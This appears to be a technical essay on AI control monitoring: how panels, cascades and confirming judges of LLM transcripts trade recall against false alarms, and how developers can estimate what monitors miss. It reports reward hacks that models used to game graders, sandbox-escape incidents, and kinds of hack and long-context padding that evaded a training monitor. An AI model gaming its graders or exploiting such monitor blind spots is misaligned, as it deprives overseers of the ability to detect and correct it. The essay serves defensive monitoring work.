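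The detector helped because it measures something else, namely how far a model's internal activations are from those for safe training conversations. But harmless conversations can be unfamiliar too. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%.

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 models on sabotaged code and found no panel that clearly beat the best single model at low false positive rates. The running example is more favorable to panels because its two judges are equally good.

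Studies of human readers often don't compare schemes at a fixed amount of review. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 breast screens from 616 to 698, and false positives from 2,312 to 2,842. We can't tell from those figures how many of the 82 extra cancers the first radiologist would have found by recalling another 530 healthy women.

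### Unanimity, majority votes and averages

A developer can also combine judges in ways that flag fewer transcripts. The table compares several rules with a single judge whose threshold is set to give the same number of false positives. The three-judge results are based on the assumptions that difficulty varies smoothly, as in the earlier beta distribution, and that all correlations are 0.39.

| Flag if | Bad transcripts caught | False positives | Caught by one judge with as many false positives |
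|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two judges flags | 75 | 1,600 | 67 |
| Both of two judges flag | 45 | 400 | 47 |
| Any of three judges flags | 81 | 2,030 | 70 |
| At least two of three flag | 61 | 740 | 56 |
| All three judges flag | 37 | 220 | 40 |

Requiring unanimity does slightly worse than giving one judge a stricter threshold, so the extra judges add cost without improving results. A majority vote of three judges catches about as many true positives as one ordinary judge, with a quarter fewer false positives. This improves precision but does little to raise recall.

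Majority votes are most useful when one judge flags far too much. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, had three small models judge whether a coding agent had agreed to run a malicious command. Across 2,813 runs, the judges flagged 95%, 22% and 72%, and the majority vote flagged 72%. A check against human labels put the true figure at about 71%, so flagging every run that any judge objected to would have included hundreds of harmless runs.

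But majority voting also missed some runs in which the agent plainly said it would execute the command, because two weaker judges outvoted the one that was right. The team recovered 67 runs by adding a fixed rule for such statements.

Averaging uses scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so it can flag a transcript that both judges found moderately suspicious but neither would have flagged alone. If the pair's scores are jointly normal and overlap as much as before, averaging them catches about 73 bad transcripts, nearly as many as the any-objection rule, with 1,600 false positives. With independent scores, averaging catches about 94 with 2,000 false positives, compared with 84 for the any-objection rule.

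As with CAISI's averaging rule, though, a judge that misses a problem can cancel out another that confidently flags it. With three judges, a developer can instead take the median score, which *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, describes as the equivalent of a majority vote. The median ignores one unusually harsh judge, but it also ignores one judge that is right when the other two are wrong.

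A rule for combining judges can depend on how serious the problem is. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tested four ways of combining judges that review legal answers. The best accepted a serious label from any judge and otherwise followed the majority. In triage, one judge would be enough to flag a suspected break-in, while a suspected lapse in tone would need two.

### Adding a confirming judge

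A confirming judge reads only the transcripts the pair flags and tries to remove the harmless ones. If it keeps 90% of the bad transcripts and drops 90% of the harmless ones, about 67 bad and 160 harmless transcripts remain. A single judge with a lower threshold also catches 67 bad transcripts, but it flags ten times as many harmless ones.

Most of that improvement comes from the confirming judge, not the pair. Adding the same confirming judge after the single judge with the lower threshold would leave 60 catches and 160 false positives. Using the pair still adds seven catches for the same amount of human reading.

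This calculation assumes that the confirming judge's errors are independent of the pair's, so it keeps 90% of the bad transcripts whether one judge flagged them or both did. In practice, the confirming judge will probably reject a larger share of those that only one judge flagged, which are often subtler. Of the bad transcripts that the pair caught, both judges flagged about 45 and only one flagged the other 29. If the confirming judge kept all 45 but only half of the 29, about 60 would remain, the same number that one judge catches alone.

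In Norway's breast cancer screening program, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) studied 487,118 women screened this way. The last row of the table below counts cancers diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

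| | Both radiologists flagged | Only one flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women discussed at the meeting | 14,204 | 35,818 |
| Women dismissed | 3,234 (23%) | 27,008 (75%) |
| Cancers found after recall | 2,327 | 697 |
| Cancers found later in dismissed women | 54 | 340 |

If all the later cancers were already visible, the meeting kept 98% of the cancers that both radiologists had flagged, but only 67% of those that one had flagged. Some of the later cancers must have been new. Counting only the later cancers diagnosed between screenings raises the figures to 99% and 88%. At these rates, the meeting would keep between 64 and 71 of the pair's 75 catches, so it undid only part of the second reader's gain.

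The closest figures for language models come from Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it blocks, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding.

| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
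| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage thus dropped about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the real dangerous actions that reached it, close to the rates assumed above. However, there were only 52 real dangerous actions, and the stages judged single actions instead of whole transcripts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

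People who confirm flags may also discount a judge they consider unreliable. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that 12 of 21 surveyed readers thought the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits. It also warns that simulations can't fully predict how readers will weigh an AI's opinion in their final decision.

### When reviewers can read only 300 transcripts

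If reviewers have 50 hours, they can read 300 transcripts at ten minutes each, so the order in which they read them matters as much as which ones the judges flag.

| What the reviewers read | Bad transcripts found |
|---|---|
| 300 of the pair's flags, at random | 13 |
| 300 of one judge's flags, at random | 17 |
| 300 that both judges flagged, at random | 31 |
| One judge's 300 highest scores | 41 |
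| The pair's 300 highest average scores | 46 |
| Everything the confirming judge keeps (227 transcripts) | 67 |

When reviewers read flagged transcripts in random order, they find fewer real cases with a pair of judges than with one, because the pair's extra catches are buried among extra false alarms. They find more than either if they read in order of one judge's scores. They find the most when a second judge confirms the first judge's flags, because this shortens the list enough for them to finish it.

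Comparing how much judges find in a fixed amount of review can be misleading if their test sets contain different shares of bad transcripts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that flagging the top 10% of runs found 72% of false successes with a simple text classifier, but only 13% with the best language-model judge. The precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes in its test set by flagging 10% of runs.

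The classifier still does better when both results are converted to false positive rates. It had 72% recall at a false positive rate of about 5%, while the judge had 13% recall at about 8%. Adding the judge's scores to the classifier's improved the ranking only a little.

A list can also rank cases by how harmful the behavior would be instead of how certain it is. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, for example, gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A likely but trivial lapse can then wait while someone checks a possible data leak. Multiplying the probability of misbehavior by its severity would balance the two, but only if a severity score of 8 represents twice as much harm as a 4, which most scoring instructions don't guarantee.

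### Putting judges on a common scale

Ranking works badly if the judges use the scale differently. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score the severity of problems in 2,904 coding transcripts from 1 to 10. Most of the problems were failures that a model had inserted into real sessions, such as exposed passwords or unauthorized deletions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones.

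Two of Apollo's examples show the effect on a panel. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
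| Highest score | 7 | 7 |
| Median | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 6.0 | 3.7 |

With a threshold of 7, an any-objection panel of these three judges flags both transcripts, but only because of GPT-5.5's scores. The transcripts tie when ranked by highest score, while the production incident ranks first by median or average.

One remedy is to replace each score with the share of harmless transcripts that score at least as high with the same judge. If 1% of harmless transcripts get a 7 or more from GPT-5.5 and 1% get a 5 or more from Opus 4.8, a 7 from GPT-5.5 should count the same as a 5 from Opus 4.8. An any-objection panel can then rank each transcript by its smallest share. This corrects for a judge that generally scores transcripts too high, but not for one that does so specifically in response to tokens.

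A common scale matters even more when combining different kinds of detector. Feng and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity typically ranged from 50 to 100, while their classifier's scores were much smaller, so taking the higher number would have ignored the classifier. They used a weighted sum instead, and chose the weight without looking at the new kinds of misbehavior.

Apollo Research measures ranking and scale separately. A judge that adds two points to every score ranks transcripts perfectly, but it will set off too many alerts at a fixed threshold. Opus 4.8 ranked best, and its scores had a 0.90 correlation with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and also adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times.

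These gains are small, and Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. The reference scores also came from language models, although they matched the team's own judgment in 99 of the 100 cases it checked. Running the three models costs $0.89 per transcript, which would come to $89,000 for the whole corpus but about $1,500 for the transcripts the pair flags, so they make more sense for ranking or confirming flags than for the first reading.

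### How many false alarms can reviewers handle?

All the figures so far assume that reviewers recognize every bad transcript they read. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates security analysts who are right 90% of the time. When they reviewed every alert instead of a small share, the probability of acting on a false alarm fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. Reviewers with the same accuracy would recognize about 60 of the 67 bad transcripts that the confirming judge sends them.

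Reviewers may also become less accurate as the number of transcripts grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands while coding. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring and had other work to do, so people whose job is to look for misbehavior should do much better. But the decline is a reason to avoid giving reviewers long runs of harmless transcripts.

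Hospitals and security teams have the same problem. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to the literature cited in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), which links high override rates to frequent, low-quality alerts. Many of those overrides are correct, so the override rate doesn't measure how many real dangers clinicians miss. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. The pair in the running example does far better, since about one in 22 of its flagged transcripts is bad, and the confirming judge raises this proportion to about one in three.

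None of these studies reports how many false alarms it takes before transcript reviewers start to miss real cases. The number probably depends on how convincing the false alarms are. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), face recognition software produced fewer false matches at stricter settings, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot. A confirming judge could have the same effect by removing the obvious false alarms. Reviewers might then need more than ten minutes for each of the 160 that remain, and might get more of them wrong.

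## How can the recall gained be measured when most transcripts are never read?

The running example is invented, so we know it has exactly 100 bad transcripts. A real developer doesn't know the total, so they can't calculate the judges' recall from the flags alone.

The developer can measure how many more bad transcripts a second judge finds by having readers check only the flagged transcripts. Suppose they check every flag from two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, and confirm 60 bad transcripts from the first judge and about 15 more that only the second flagged. The panel's recall is then about 1.25 times the first judge's, however many bad transcripts there are in total. Reading the roughly 620 transcripts that the second judge adds takes about 100 hours. The gain in percentage points, however, depends on the unknown total. Recall rises from 60% to 75% if there are 100 bad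 transcripts, but only from 6% to 7.5% if there are 1,000.

A cascade is harder to check, because the catches it loses are among the transcripts the screen discarded. The screen in the earlier example discards 89,915 transcripts, five of them bad. Running the strong judge on a random 10,000 of these would nearly double the cost of the cascade, and more often than not the sample would contain none of the five. Even if the strong judge found no bad transcripts in the sample, the cascade could still be losing up to about 25 catches, in addition to the 76 or so it makes.

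### Tests on known positives

Developers can estimate recall directly by running judges on transcripts they already know are bad. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a test. Anthropic ran a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models misbehave more widely. It reliably detected all of those datasets. It also detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue if they had appeared in training.

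That 90% is a share of hacks, not of transcripts. A rewarded hack can recur thousands of times in training, so a monitor might detect it while flagging only 20% of the transcripts that contain it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of hacks it tested. If the 90% represents 9 of 10 hacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to nearly 100%, and if it represents 90 of 100, from 82% to 95%.

The monitor did not reliably detect several kinds of hack:

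- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor recorded as inefficient tool use.
- The model completed only the part of the task that would be graded, or looked for tasks that offered "free points".
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer.
- The model used a hack that an inoculation prompt had described as permissible. Such a prompt tells a model during training that a certain hack is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break rules in general.

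A list like this is more useful for choosing a second judge than the 90% figure. A judge that never sees the inoculation prompt would probably flag the last kind of hack. Confident wrong answers could easily mislead a second language model too, so a program that checks the answer would be a better addition.

Anthropic also tested the monitors it uses on internal traffic. The current version of one monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behavior, but only 5 of 7 real internal transcripts selected for recklessness or security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to establish that the monitor does worse on real ones. Length lowered the monitor's detection rate here too, from 87% to 63% on a set of hard test transcripts when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

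A developer can test a whole cascade by adding known positives to live traffic. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to one day's traffic, and its second stage, which removes 95% of the first stage's flags, kept four of them. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The second stage also missed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the first stage flagged both incidents, but the cascade never brought them to a researcher.

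### Finding known incidents again

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents the company already knew about. Assuming the incidents are independent, a scan with recall *R* finds all four with probability *R*⁴, which is 5% when *R* is 0.47. So the result supports a recall of about 47% or more, with 95% confidence.

Even that bound is probably too high. Anthropic knew that all four incidents involved internet access when it chose to search for IP addresses and web addresses. The four also came from tests built by the same partner and had the same cause, a misconfiguration that left the internet connected. If they count as only one independent example, the bound falls to 5%. The bound also applies only to incidents of this kind.

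When a monitor catches an incident it was built to catch, that is weak evidence of its recall. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch the behavior in the three incidents it studied in depth. It has also added an offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these. The results for auto mode and the older offline monitor are better evidence, because Anthropic didn't build either for this failure. Those two missed different incidents, so at least one of them caught each of the three. But zero joint misses in three incidents is compatible with a joint miss rate as high as 63%.

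### Why known positives tend to be the easy ones

Most known positives are known because a judge flagged them or a person noticed them. The table shows how this distorts the results for the two correlated judges in the running example.

| Known positives | First judge's recall | Second judge's recall | Panel's recall | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 bad transcripts | 60% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
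| The 60 that the first judge flagged | 100% | 76% | 100% | None |
| The 75 that either judge flagged | 80% | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

Both biased samples make recall look too high, but they can make the gain look either too low or too high. A developer who tests a new judge only on transcripts the old judge caught will conclude that the new judge adds nothing. One who pools the transcripts that either judge caught will overstate the gain, because the sample leaves out the 25 that both missed.

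Synthetic positives avoid this problem, but they cover only the misbehavior their writers thought of, and a fault that a model inserts may leave clearer traces than a real one.

### Reading transcripts that no judge flagged

Random reading has no such bias. The single judge in the running example passes 98,941 transcripts, of which 40 are bad. If people read a random 3,000 of these, which takes about 500 hours, and find nothing, there could still be about 100 misses among all the passed transcripts at 95% confidence. With 60 confirmed catches, that means recall could be as low as 38%. With 40 misses, readers would find nothing 29% of the time.

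Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reviewing transcripts from training and automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't use a model's scores. Anthropic says they "did not observe many important false negatives". If they spent 50 hours, at ten minutes per transcript, and chose 40% of the transcripts at random, they read about 120 random transcripts. Even if they found no misses in those 120, the judges could still have missed problems in up to 2.5% of the transcripts they passed, so the check is useful for common failures but not for rare ones.

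The readers' mistakes can badly distort the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against imperfect human labels describe a judge's agreement with the human, not with the truth. If a reader wrongly called 1% of harmless transcripts bad, the sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 false finds, which would add about 1,000 false misses to the estimate for the pile. A second person should therefore check every find.

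### Sampling by score or disagreement

Importance sampling, described earlier as a way to set a screen's threshold, also makes this kind of reading more informative. Pinterest uses it to estimate what share of views go to content that violates its policies, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

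views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. A developer can do the same with transcripts by leaving out the views.

The benefit depends on how many of the misses have suspicious scores. If the judge's scores follow the normal curves used earlier, the top-scoring 5% of the transcripts it passed contain about 25 of its 40 misses. The best way to divide 3,000 readings is then to take about 700 from that group and 2,300 from the rest. On average, readers would find 3.8 misses, compared with 1.2 from random reading, and the standard error of the estimated total would fall from 36 to 27. Random reading would need about 5,000 transcripts to be as precise.

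That is a real saving, but an error of 27 is still large when the true number is 40. Most of the error comes from the 15 misses with unremarkable scores, because each one that readers happen to find stands for about 40 others.

The developer can find misses much more efficiently by reading transcripts on which the judges disagree. Among the about 620 transcripts that only the second judge flags, roughly one in 41 is bad, compared with one in 3,900 among those that both judges pass. But the 25 bad transcripts that both judges miss are all in the latter group, so the developer still needs to read a random sample of that group to estimate the panel's recall.

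Having a language model read the transcripts would make much larger samples affordable. At Pinterest, using a language model cut labeling costs by more than a factor of 10. But Dobi and colleagues warn that false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare. Among transcripts that both judges passed, a labeler that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce about 98 false flags and at most 25 correct ones. It would probably also miss many of the harmful transcripts that the judges missed.

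### Estimating misses from the overlap between judges

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate undiscovered defects, with each inspector's list treated as one catch. For two judges,

estimated total = first judge's catches × second judge's catches / transcripts both caught.

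If two judges catch bad transcripts independently, the share of the second judge's catches that the first also caught should equal the first judge's recall. For example, if there are 100 bad transcripts and each judge has 60% recall, each would catch 60 and they would both catch 36 of the same ones. The estimated total is then 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct.

Two judges with a miss correlation of 0.39 catch about 45 of the same transcripts, which gives an estimated total of only 79. The panel's 75 catches then look like 94% recall, when true recall is 75%. This error is especially misleading because the panel appears more complete as the judges' misses overlap more.

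Only confirmed catches should go into the formula. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that in wildlife studies, errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimate. False alarms have the same effect here. Each judge flags 1,059 transcripts and both flag about 440 of them, so raw flags would give an estimate of about 2,500 bad transcripts.

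Shared failures can badly bias this method's estimates. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and shut down the relays that carried their logs, so that both logs lost records in the same outage. The 95% interval computed from these two logs alone contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of 316 to 353.

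Comparing the combined logs with a record of the system's final state worked far better. The interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. The final state also misses some actions, such as those the agent later undid, but not because of the outages that affect the logs. A developer could likewise compare a panel's catches with those of a program that checks what each run changed.

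Even this comparison can fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. Misbehavior that judges find hard to recognize and that the program can't detect would cause the same problem.

One remedy is to allow for some dependence between the lists and report a range of estimates. Theodoro did this with the odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of an action being on one list are when it is on the other list than when it is not. Allowing ratios of up to 2 covered nearly all of the log runs. But the judges in the running example have a ratio of about 5.4, so allowing ratios from 1 to 2 would put the panel's recall between 89% and 94%, far above the true 75%.

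A third judge provides more information, because a model can then estimate how much each pair overlaps. It must still assume that there is no further dependence among all three. Under that assumption,

estimated joint misses = *n*₁₂₃ × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *n*₃ / (*n*₁₂ × *n*₁₃ × *n*₂₃),

where *n*₁₂₃ is the number that all three judges caught, *n*₁ the number that only the first caught, and *n*₁₂ the number that only the first and second caught. The table applies both formulas to the two possibilities described earlier, where each judge has 60% recall and each pair has a miss correlation of 0.375.

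| | Two judges, estimated recall | Two judges, true recall | Three judges, estimated recall | Three judges, true recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty varies smoothly | 94% | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| A fifth of bad transcripts are invisible | 94% | 75% | 98% | 79% |

If difficulty varies smoothly, adding a third judge nearly corrects the estimate. If no judge can detect a fifth of the bad transcripts, adding the third judge makes the estimate worse, because the formula correctly describes the detectable transcripts and leaves out the rest. With real counts, random variation would add to these errors. Theodoro cites an attempt to use capture-recapture on labeling errors found by language-model judges. The intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

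Other models that work without labels have similar problems. In tests with correlated judgments, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model assuming independence produced 95% intervals for the error rate that contained the true value only 48% to 59% of the time. Allowing for correlation raised this to between 93% and 97%. But without labels, the estimated prevalence of the behavior was still off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 when people had labeled some of the items.

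Staff reports can serve as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate of a judge's recall. OpenAI found that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported, which would imply 100% recall if the monitor and employees detected cases independently. But both are likely to notice the blatant cases, so true recall may be lower. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic.

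### What disagreement alone can prove

When two judges disagree about a transcript, at least one of them must be wrong. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this to test judges without labels. A developer sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program checks every way the correct answers could be divided among the verdict types. If there is no division under which both judges could meet the standard, at least one of them must fall short. For example, two graders disagreed so much about 25 pairs of chatbot answers that they couldn't both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict.

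In the running example, suppose the developer requires both judges to have at least 90% recall and a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. The judges disagree on about 1,240 transcripts, which is too many for both to meet that standard, so the alarm goes off. If the developer allows a false positive rate of 1%, the alarm doesn't go off, even though the judges' true recall is 60%. The 440 transcripts that both judges flagged could be exactly the bad ones, which would give both judges perfect recall and a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

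An alarm can therefore prove that something is wrong, but it can't show which judge is at fault. The absence of an alarm proves nothing, and joint misses don't trigger an alarm because the judges agree on them.

### Correcting the number of flags for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of transcripts it flags, *p*, gives an estimate of the base rate:

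base rate = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The judge in the running example flags 1.059% of transcripts, so the formula gives 0.059% / 59%, or 0.1%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) uses an equivalent formula to correct accuracy scores, with error rates estimated from a human-labeled set. The paper shows that the correction stays unbiased when the labeled set has a different base rate from the data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

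At a low base rate, the formula needs an extremely precise false positive rate. Measuring the rate as 0.9% instead of 1% would raise the estimate from 100 bad transcripts to about 270, and measuring it as 1.1% would make the estimate negative. Keeping this error within about 17 bad transcripts would require measuring the rate on nearly four million harmless transcripts.

Having people check the flags removes that problem. The estimated total is then the number of confirmed catches divided by recall, or 60 / 0.6 = 100. But the recall figure has to come from known positives. If those are too easy to catch and recall appears to be 80%, the estimate falls to 75, and the developer will think the judge missed 15 bad transcripts instead of 40.

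### Counting joint misses on the same positives

The most informative test is to run every judge on the same labeled positives and count how many all of them miss. This measures how much the judges' misses overlap, which would otherwise have to be assumed. The developer should set the thresholds beforehand, record each judge's verdict on each positive, and report how many positives every judge missed and how many only the new judge caught.

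Suppose the two correlated judges read 100 positives and both miss the same 25. The panel's recall is then 75%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 83%. The second judge catches 15 positives that the first misses, and the table shows how precisely this measures the gain.

| Labeled positives | Caught only by the second judge | Gain in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15 points | 3 to 38 points |
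| 100 | 15 | 15 points | 9 to 24 points |
| 300 | 45 | 15 points | 11 to 20 points |

An independent second judge would add 24 points of recall. With 20 positives, the developer can't tell whether the actual second judge adds almost nothing or more than 24 points. With 100 positives, a gain of 24 points is just outside the interval.

The positives should come from sources that don't depend on the judges being tested, such as random reading, rule-based checks, outside reports and incidents discovered through their effects. Synthetic positives could be easier to detect, so their results belong in a separate row. The developer should also run the judges on a random sample of ordinary transcripts at the same thresholds, to compare the panel with a single judge that raises as many false alarms.

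For a cascade, the same record should show which positives each stage discarded. If the strong judge also reads the positives that the screen discarded, the developer can see how many of them it would have caught. This takes much less work than searching for missed positives among 90,000 discarded transcripts.

Several runs from one incident are not independent positives. If the 100 positives come from 20 incidents with five runs each, and the correlation between results within an incident is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent positives. The interval for a 15-point gain then widens to roughly 5 to 32 points.
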